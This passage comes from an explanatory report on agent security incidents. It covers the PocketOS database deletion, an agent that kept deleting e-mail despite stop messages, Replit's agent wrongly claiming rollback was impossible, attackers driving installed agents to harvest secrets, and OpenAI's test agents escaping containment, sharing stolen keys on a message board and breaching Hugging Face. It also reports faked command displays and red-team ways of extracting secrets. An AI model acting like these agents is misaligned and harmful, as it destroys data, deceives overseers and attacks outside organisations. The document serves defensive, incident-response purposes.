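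Codex can also copy command output to a company's logging system. OpenAI says this export is off by default and hides the user's prompts unless someone chooses to include them. However, the exported record of each tool call contains a snippet of the output, so a secret in a failed test's error message can reach the logs even when prompts are hidden.

### Keys published in public code

Credentials also leak when programmers accidentally publish them with their code. GitGuardian, which sells software that searches for such leaks, publishes yearly counts in its *State of Secrets Sprawl*. The 2026 edition, as quoted by Vaughan, found 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub during 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before. The number of leaked keys for AI services rose by 81 per cent to 1,275,105. About 3.2 per cent of code changes made with AI assistance contained secrets, roughly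 double the usual rate.

Doubling the usual rate would mean about 16 extra leaks per 1,000 changes. The comparison doesn't show that the AI tools caused the extra leaks. People who use these tools may be less experienced on average, or may build more small projects that connect to outside services, and either would raise the rate. The rise in leaked AI keys probably also reflects how many more people now have such keys.

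These figures show that secrets leak into public code on a large scale. They don't cover thefts or the secrets in transcripts and snapshots on private laptops. An agent that can upload changes could cause such a leak by including `.env`, which holds the web shop's database password, in a commit (a saved set of changes). A scanner that checks each commit before it leaves the laptop would catch many such mistakes, but it would miss the same kinds of secrets as the redaction filters.

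### Agents that any colleague could use

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* summarises six months of tests in which the company's AI red team tried to break into agents, going beyond reading code and files. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time, and most took requests through a workplace chat program. The tests were closer to experiments than audits, but the targets were agents that people had set up for real work.

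The most common failure concerned who could talk to the agent. Several agents held individual users' credentials but answered any authorised person on the internal network. If the developer at the web shop connected an agent to the staff chat and gave it her own GitHub login, a temporary worker in customer service could ask it to change the shop's code, and GitHub would record the change as the developer's. The worker would not need to steal the login, although NVIDIA's testers were often able to steal credentials too.

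The other recurring failures were tools that could run any command, unrestricted outgoing network connections, and secrets the agent could read in plain text. The testers found tokens in code repositories, `.env` files, shell histories and environment variables. NVIDIA considers environment variables a reasonable place for secrets in a container that runs only the operator's own code, but unsafe when an agent can run commands there. Anthropic's advice on configuration files therefore solves only part of the problem.

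Network limits slowed the testers down and made their results less reliable, but did not always protect the secrets, because the testers could often get the agent to reveal them in the chat. A network allow-list restricts what the agent's commands can contact, but it does not block the agent's replies to whoever is talking to it.

The safeguard the testers met most often was a written instruction to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking the first, and they routinely got past both. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents were tested or broken into, so readers can't tell how common these failures are, even inside one company. It also recommends its own sandbox, OpenShell, among other products. But the failures it reports match weaknesses that outside researchers found in the design of such agents, and a company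 has little to gain from inventing faults in agents on its own network.

NVIDIA lists control over access to the agent first among its recommendations, ahead of sandboxes and secret storage. It advises operators to restrict each agent to named users and to give it the same permissions as the person making the request. In the web shop's chat, the agent would then have the temporary worker's permissions when handling her request, and GitHub would refuse the change as it would if she tried to make it herself.

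## Accident reports of deleted data and ignored stop commands

The tokens that NVIDIA's testers found in readable files could have done harm even without an attacker. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software, found a similar token during routine work and used it to delete the company's live database. Three other cases from 2025 and 2026 involve a deleted mailbox, another deleted database and a theft of secrets.

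Four cases can't show how common such accidents are. People publish the sessions that went wrong, and nobody counts the ones that went well, so the accident rate is unknown. Most of the accounts also come from people with a stake in the story, such as a founder who blames his suppliers for lost data or a supplier defending its product. The reports are still useful for tracing how an accident happened, especially where two parties describe the same events.

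### The deletion at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April, the agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers test changes before customers see them. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day.

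1. The agent met what Crane calls a credential mismatch, presumably a login that some service wouldn't accept.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage area at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.

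The volume held the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. He had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says nothing warned him it could also delete volumes.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, though this one fits the request the agent sent. The agent also quoted a rule it said it had broken, against running destructive commands that nobody had requested. The quoted rule covered only commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, but even a broader rule would have worked only if the model obeyed it.

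On Saturday morning, car rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Some newer PocketOS customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment service was still billing them.

Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, describes an outage of more than 30 hours. Crane's post gives a similar figure, but he wrote it before he had the missing data back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, says he announced the recovery on Sunday, while Farrant says Monday. Time zones might explain the difference. Either way, the data was missing for about two days or slightly longer.

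Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come before they connected, although Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion. An operator can prepare by finding out who at the hosting company can restore deleted data and how to reach them on a weekend.

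### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Railway published its version on its company blog a few days later. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms Crane's account of the token, the request and the immediate deletion, but differs from it on several other points.

| | Crane, before the recovery | Abdelwahab, after it |
|---|---|---|
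| Token scope | Every Railway token can do everything | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account |
| Deletion without an undo period | A basic flaw in an API that Railway promotes to users of agents | A gap in an old part of the API; the dashboard already had an undo period |
| Backups | Stored in the volume and deleted with it | Only looked unavailable; Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" |

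On the first point, Abdelwahab is right that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, though he admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. But a narrower token might not have saved the database. These limits determine where a token works, and Abdelwahab doesn't say that they restrict what it can do there. If the web domains belonged to the live system, a token limited to that system could probably still have deleted the live volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains.

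Railway's documentation supports what Crane said about backups. Its *Backups* page lists "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" as a known limitation, and still did in November 2026. Before the accident, a customer, tlonny, had raised the problem in the help forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, worried that wiping the live volume by mistake would delete the backups too.

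Abdelwahab explains that the deletion spread from the volume to the records of its backups, so the backups no longer appeared on the customer's screen. A usable copy must have survived, since the data was recovered, but neither he nor Cooper says plainly whether it was one of PocketOS's own backups or one of Railway's disaster backups. The difference matters to other customers, who can rely only on copies they can restore themselves or that a contract promises them. According to Railway's guide for Postgres database users, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, if a volume or project is deleted, only copies that customers have exported and stored elsewhere survive.

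Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic, the companies behind the agent, for comment. After the recovery, Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* that it had seen no statement from either. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists significant data loss but doesn't mention that the data was recovered.

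### What would have saved the database

Railway changed the API within days. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, a volume deleted through the API now stays recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted from the dashboard already did. Railway also delays deleting the backups. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes, so with these changes he could have undone it himself. A kill switch would have been too slow, because the agent needed only one request to delete the volume.

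The 48-hour undo period can expire before anyone notices a deletion. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed. The undo period also may not cover data wiped from a volume that still exists. In May 2026 another customer, muckenhammer-create, asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after accidentally replacing a database volume. The reply said that a deleted volume could be restored for 48 hours, but apparently offered no such help for a wiped one.

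The first missing safeguard was keeping the token out of the agent's reach. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that when people on social media said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". The difference matters little to an operator, since the agent could reach the token either way. Running the agent in a container with only the staging project would have helped if the file with the token was outside that project, but Crane doesn't say where it was. A search for stored tokens before the session might have found it in either case.

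A separate backup would have limited the damage even if Railway had recovered nothing. Railway's Postgres guide shows how to export the database every night, which would have reduced PocketOS's loss from three months of bookings to a day at most. However, the guide's example stores the copy in the same Railway project as the database, where a token for the whole account might be able to delete it too. The guide also allows for storage outside Railway, which is safer when an agent might find a Railway token.

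Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools and lets the user choose which projects an agent may use. His conclusion that an agent can't go rogue there is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool, and one with a shell and an old token on disk can bypass the server. The agent at PocketOS bypassed the dashboard's undo period in much the same way.

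### A mailbox and a series of stop commands

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had been deleting her e-mail and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her posts. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox and had added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting anyway. After several messages had no effect, she ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and killed all its processes.

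Yue thinks the agent lost her instruction during compaction, when a harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and every e-mail the agent reads counts towards the limit. Yue gave her instruction early, so it was in the part that the harness summarised. If the summary included her request to tidy the inbox but left out her wish to approve each step, that condition would no longer have been in the model's input.

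This would also explain why the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Suppose the model can take in 100,000 words and each e-mail adds 200. A test inbox of 50 e-mails adds 10,000 words, so the harness never has to compact the context, but an inbox of 2,000 adds 400,000 words, and the harness has to compact it several times. An operator testing this should use invented e-mails, and enough of them to trigger compaction.

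The explanation is plausible, but Yue herself wasn't sure of the cause. She had earlier deleted instructions to be proactive from the agent's files, and wrote that she might have missed one.

It is also unclear whether Yue sent a valid stop command. PC Gamer reports that another user told her the word "stop" by itself would have made OpenClaw abort its task, and that she would have had to repeat it if several tasks were queued. Her screenshots show "do not do that" and longer messages containing "stop", but not the word alone. If the other user was right, OpenClaw had a stop control that responded only to that exact word, and it passed everything else to the model as ordinary conversation. Users who haven't practised with a control like that can easily miss it in a panic.

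PC Gamer's reporter found the missing "stop" strange and suggested the incident might not be real. The public evidence is essentially Yue's own posts and screenshots. Windows Central and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) both say the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), based on a single news article, says only that the agent tried to delete them.

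Crane's post about PocketOS describes a similar incident from December 2025. A Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to prevent this. Crane was collecting evidence against Cursor at the time, so his summary needs some caution.

Read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented the deletion Yue describes, because any attempt to delete e-mails would have failed even if the agent had lost her instruction. The agent only had to make suggestions, so it didn't need permission to delete anything.

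She also had no way to stop the agent from her phone that did not depend on the agent itself. Many e-mail services let users withdraw a program's access from any web browser. If OpenClaw's access could be withdrawn this way, doing so might have been quicker than running to the computer, but it would not have restored the e-mails already deleted.

Afterwards the agent apologised and told Yue it had saved a rule in its memory that it must show her a plan and wait for approval. A saved rule may survive compaction better than an instruction in the conversation, because a harness can load it again. But the agent would still have the same power to delete e-mails.

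### Replit and the rollback that worked

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a website where people build software by describing it to an agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody, including the agent, was supposed to change anything. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent still deleted a live database with thousands of entries.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that Replit couldn't roll back to an earlier one, according to his posts on X, which LatestLY reproduced. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

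Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim in Replit's documentation. According to a passage from it quoted in The Stack, a rollback also reverses database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the feature. Tom's Hardware wrote that the agent had apparently tried to cover up what it had done, but the wrong answer doesn't by itself show an intention to deceive.

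The false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. The software engineer Jack Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that Lemkin got his data back because he went against the agent's advice. At PocketOS, too, the recent data was at first wrongly thought to be lost. After a deletion, an operator should read the provider's documentation, ask its staff and try every restore option before accepting a loss. Meanwhile, the operator should leave the damaged system as it is, because new work may overwrite recoverable data.

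The agent had no separate database for development. If it had worked in one, without access to the live database, it could have deleted only test data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and live databases. He also announced better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The planning mode will help only if the software enforces it, as the Cursor bug shows.

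According to the documentation that The Stack quotes, rollback affects the development environment. Users who now have separate development and live databases should check that they can also roll back the live one.

### Outsiders who used the agents already installed

In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular software build tool, on npm, the public service many projects download packages from. Security researchers call the attack s1ngularity, after a word in the names of the repositories where stolen data appeared.

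When a developer installed one of the altered versions, a hidden program ran under her account and collected credentials. It also looked for a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. If it found one, it started the agent with permission prompts turned off and asked it to search the computer for files likely to contain secrets. The program then uploaded what it had collected to public repositories it created under the victims' own GitHub accounts.

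The attackers got in without using the agent, and their hidden program already had the developer's rights, so it could have searched her files on its own. The agent made the search more flexible because the attackers could describe what they wanted in ordinary language instead of listing every file name in advance. Permission prompts offered no protection because whoever starts an agent can usually choose its settings.

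If the web shop's developer had installed an altered version on her laptop, it could have read her SSH keys, cloud login and deployment token. Installing packages in a container without these secrets would have protected them. A network allow-list that included GitHub might not have stopped the upload.

Waiting a few days before installing new versions would also have avoided this attack, since the altered versions were available for only a few hours. But the delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so a company that adopts it needs a way to make exceptions.

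Victims who removed the altered package still had to replace every credential that the hidden program or the agent could have read, and check their GitHub accounts for repositories they hadn't created. Short-lived tokens in those repositories might have expired before anyone found them.

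## How laboratories responded when their agents reached outside systems

In the Nx case, attackers used agents that their victims had installed. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI later published dated accounts of what its staff saw and decided, so other operators can see how a large laboratory tried to stop its own agents.

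The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of test tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes without direct internet access. To measure the most the models could do, it left off the filters that block attacks in its public products. The agents could still install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. They were supposed to work alone, but many used the store to exchange messages, and some found a way through it to the internet, where they looked for ways to cheat on the test.

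### What OpenAI saw and decided

The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which gives times in UTC.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory. Around then, an internal team noticed this and saw an agent using the message board | Leaders of the July response did not know about the board or its importance |
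| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported agents probing the internal network | Responders traced this to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found signs of an intruder with administrator rights in Artifactory | Took the service offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | A rebuilt Artifactory was running | Resumed cyber evaluations |
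| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 reported unusual activity linked to Artifactory | Began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | Told Hugging Face, blocked ExploitGym from starting and cut network access |
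| 23 July | Responders reported the known workloads of the main model's family shut down | Locked down the models |
| 29 July | Another version from the same family turned up | Shut it down |

The on-call staff who responded on 27 June had already seen that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why they let the run continue. Perhaps probing a network looked normal for a hacking test. Pausing one run would presumably have caused little disruption, but it might not have prevented the intrusion two weeks later, because other runs used the same Artifactory store.

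The restart on 7 July looks like the bigger mistake. Responders had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but OpenAI had not yet understood what the message board and internet access meant for containment. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board. A rule of resuming only when investigators can explain the important events would have delayed the restart.

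OpenAI's two accounts, both published on 26 August, differ slightly on the early signs. The technical report says some of them could have triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they should have triggered one.

On 19 July, responders began stopping runs five and a half hours after the alert. During those hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secret store, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. They also created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later. OpenAI's summary dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but its table of events shows responders stopping runs the day before.

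### One credential for many workloads

Many of OpenAI's research workloads (jobs on shared computers, such as training runs or evaluations) used the same Artifactory credential by design, so that agents could install packages. The credential also let agents leave files that other agents could read, so they didn't need to exploit any weakness to set up the first message board. In June, agents used the same credential as the starting point for gaining administrator rights.

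Sharing a credential also makes an incident harder to investigate. If thousands of agents hold the same credential, responders can't tell from its name in a log entry which agent to stop. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

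Because revoking a shared credential also stops the harmless workloads, a pause becomes more expensive, and staff may hesitate for that reason.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but the rebuilt store still accepted some requests from programs that hadn't logged in, and agents used these to leave messages. The store also issued anonymous users access tokens valid for a year. METR believes that Artifactory isn't designed to keep users' activity separate, and that agents could leave messages with only the permissions needed to install packages.

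The shared service was therefore part of the problem, whatever credentials the agents held. A separate store for each run would have kept the agents apart, whereas separate credentials would only have shown who was writing to the store. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from this research environment. A small operator can also remove shared storage or give each agent its own. If the web shop's two agents share a package cache or a temporary folder, text that one leaves there can influence the other.

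### Secrets that a later agent found

On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its login tokens. A stolen signing key is more dangerous than a stolen token because whoever holds it can make new tokens that the service accepts, even after the operator revokes the existing ones.

The agents left key material, and code for using it, in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone on the network could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents running on a different model in a different evaluation run found this material and made themselves administrators again. As OpenAI points out, the agents could generate a new credential at any time, so they didn't need to keep a hidden program running.

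Even successfully halting every process on 13 July would not have removed this danger. A key in a shared folder stays there after the processes stop, and the next agent with access to the folder can use whatever the last one left.

Agents also shared secrets through the message board. On 10 July an agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board, where agents in later evaluations could use them. Credentials for Hugging Face's live systems appeared there the next day.

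After an incident, operators should include caches, temporary folders and build storage in their search for what agents left behind. Signing keys should be among the credentials they replace early.

Deleting files on a schedule would help even when nobody suspects a problem. If the agents left the key material there on 13 July, clearing the storage every 24 hours would have removed it by 14 July, five days before the second group found it. The schedule would have to cover files that agents create as well as old packages.

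### A stop that OpenAI had to repeat

OpenAI carried out shutdowns on six dates in July, and the scope changed almost every time. It stopped a service on 5 July, then an evaluation and what the agents had built around it on 19 and 20 July. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. On 23 July, OpenAI stopped all known workloads of a family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. Another shutdown followed on 29 July.

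Each of these stops could miss something. The same models could still work on other tasks after ExploitGym was stopped. Stopping the known workloads missed a checkpoint, a saved version of a model from one point in its training, because nobody had listed it. It was probably easy to overlook because it received little traffic.

On 28 July, in an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the research model involved. That may have been true of the version it meant, but the next day responders found an additional checkpoint, six days after the model family's workloads had been reported shut down.

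It is safer to start with the servers that run the models and list every version that has answered a request than to rely on what each team remembers, which will probably be incomplete. OpenAI's Control Room checks jobs at this central point. The server records have to go back far enough to catch rarely used versions. If a checkpoint answers one request every four days, a search of one day's records has a one in four chance of finding it, while a search of 30 days will find it.

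### The 30-minute rule and who may decide

OpenAI's main change is that staff who are unsure about one of the most serious alerts are now expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The company's monitoring software examines a model's written reasoning and its actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. Within 30 minutes of the page, staff are expected to either show that the alert is false or pause the activity.

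A separate target is to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software detecting something. If both steps take the full time allowed, about an hour passes before anyone pauses the agent. That is much faster than the response on 19 July, but still long enough for an agent to do a lot of damage.

The rule also depends on what counts as a false alarm. The alert on 27 June was accurate, since the agents were probing the network, but responders had an explanation for it. If staff treat "this is part of the test" as proof that an alert is false, they could make the same decision again. OpenAI is writing a list of triggers that should prevent this, including attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between separate runs, whatever the agent is working on.

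A published rule doesn't guarantee a stop either, as the long delay in stopping a research agent in September showed.

Two other measures were still in development when OpenAI published its report:

- Tools that let responders halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task. Staff wouldn't have to find each run first.
- Automatic termination if the people paged don't respond within a short period. OpenAI hasn't said how long.

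OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. The report doesn't identify who will make each decision. For an operator with only a few staff, naming one person and a deputy for each would be enough.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. OpenAI also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so the estimate may not apply as well to other kinds of incident. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, did not prevent it.

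Monitoring of this kind existed before July but didn't run on these evaluations. OpenAI now requires it whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks). OpenAI also kept many workloads paused until it could move them to stricter environments, and gave priority to safety research.

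The tests also lacked the instructions and harness of OpenAI's public products. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that adding them could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems. But these additions don't block attacks, and a 100-fold reduction would still have left about seven of the roughly 700 agents taking part.

### How Hugging Face contained an unknown intruder

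Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, but did not know whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to separate real security signals from everyday noise, and that several signals together revealed the break-in.

Staff closed the weaknesses the agents had used to get in, removed the agents from the affected systems and rebuilt the compromised machines. They replaced the credentials they knew were affected and began replacing others as a precaution. On 16 July the company told the public about the attack, although it still didn't know which model was behind it. It advised users to replace their access tokens and reported the incident to law enforcement.

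The agents gained their first foothold on a Saturday, and within 13 hours they had administrator access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that alerts were slower that weekend, though the disclosure doesn't include the response time.

Replacing credentials quickly also helped identify the source. When OpenAI called Hugging Face on 20 July to warn about stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned from this that its own agents were responsible. The two companies then found the same server name and outside storage account in their investigations. A dated list of revoked credentials can therefore help two organisations discover that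 they are investigating the same event.

It is less clear what ended the intrusion. OpenAI credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping it. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July but doesn't know why. Hugging Face's containment and the end of those runs may both have contributed.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cyber evaluations for agents that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review, and by the next day it had found three incidents involving six runs.

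In each incident, a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, left the connection open. In the most serious incident, models reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

The earliest incidents, from April, went unnoticed for about three months. The evidence was in the transcripts all that time, and Anthropic found it within two days of starting to look. A regular automated search for connections to unexpected hosts might have revealed the problem in the spring. A simpler check would have been trying to reach an outside website from the test environment before the first run.

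Anthropic identified the incidents on a Friday and notified the organisations the following Monday. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything. They could have spent that weekend replacing exposed credentials, so Anthropic should have contacted them sooner. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files.

| | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
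|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful activity | 11–13 July | 11–13 July | From April |
| How the company noticed | Its own alert, then contact with Hugging Face | Its own monitoring | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Evaluations stopped or intrusion contained | From 19 July | By 16 July | 23 July |
| Affected organisations informed | 20 July | Not applicable; advised its users on 16 July | 27 July |
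| Public disclosure | 21 July | 16 July | 30 July |

Anthropic's pauses depended on the risk. Reuters reported on 31 August that the company had paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and internal ones only briefly. The external evaluations had by then resumed with new safeguards. According to OODA Loop, a technology news site, Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, and some remained paused pending a manual review or better monitoring.

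Anthropic's explanation changed. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had wrong information about their surroundings. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not warned it of "misalignment of this severity". It has since added a test with a misconfigured hacking task that has no permitted solution.

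Sealing the environment would not have been a complete remedy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on live systems.

When they saw signs that a target was real, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

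Tasks that agents couldn't complete contributed to the incidents at both companies. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude had trouble reaching its intended target before it turned to a real one. At OpenAI, the 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task, asking for help or stopping safely. Similarly, the developer at the web shop can check that the test can run before she leaves the agent alone for the evening, and tell it to report back if it can't repair the test with the access it has.

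### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the researchers read dated from 7 July or later.

The review didn't cover the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, OpenAI's investigation or its planned changes. METR also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. So no one outside OpenAI has confirmed its account of the repeated stops, who knew what, or why staff allowed the run to continue in June.

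OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledges that wanting companies to remain willing to share confidential information affected some drafting decisions. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

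METR found in its review that agents had made it look as if they had run a different command from the real one in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two statements may concern different records, but the faked commands are another reason for investigators to check transcripts against independent logs.

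The companies' first explanations of the break-in also call for caution. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents broke in to obtain test solutions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a similar conclusion from Hugging Face's technical timeline. METR later found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. They already had a way to produce the answers but expected the scoring software to reject them.

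Hugging Face and OpenAI also differed in how quickly they published details. Hugging Face released a 23-page account in late July, when OpenAI gave a short update (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI released its full report four weeks later.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would need to run the models involved and examine the training data. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an outside review with METR that would include all the transcripts and some access to the models.

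## What incident collections, surveys and laws show about stopping AI systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop their agents. No US law written for AI gave anyone else the power to order a stop. *The Law of Stop*, by Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examines how often anyone stops a harmful AI system and what existing rules require. Perez studied about 1,400 reported incidents and 40 laws, standards and company policies.

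### How Perez chose and coded the incidents

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving AI. Its May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop his rules for classifying incidents. He then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classify the other 1,400 without access to the other model's answers.

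The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

The two models gave the same answer in 91 per cent of cases on the first question, 80 per cent on the second and 60 per cent on the third. Some of that agreement is chance, since two coders who always answered "no stop" would agree every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement while 0 means no better than chance. The scores were a modest 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32, although kappa tends to look low when most cases have the same answer.

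Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand and decided the cases involving agentic systems or physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models agreed and changed his coding of five, which suggests that two models can make the same mistake.

### Most of the systems kept running

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Perez's definition of a stop is strict and excludes withdrawing a system after the harm is complete. For example, a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but he still counts this as no stop.

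Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system, the closest equivalent to a kill switch. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the remaining 34.

Perez found that a stop was possible, at least in principle, in all 972 incidents without one. In 340, someone could have used an existing stop but didn't. In the other 632, nobody had set one up. In 506 of those, people had the technology to stop the system but lacked the legal or institutional authority, and in 126 they lacked the technology.

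An AI system can keep running because the authority or the technology to stop it is missing. Nobody stopped COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias, but the courts that heard challenges let its use continue. The technology was missing in a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, when the car's software couldn't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky in time to brake.

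The figure of 506 warrants some caution. Perez argues for new stopping laws, and under his rules he counts deepfakes and similar material spread through platforms as legal gaps. A reader who thinks platforms can't reliably filter such material would classify many of these cases as technical instead.

### What was missing for agentic systems

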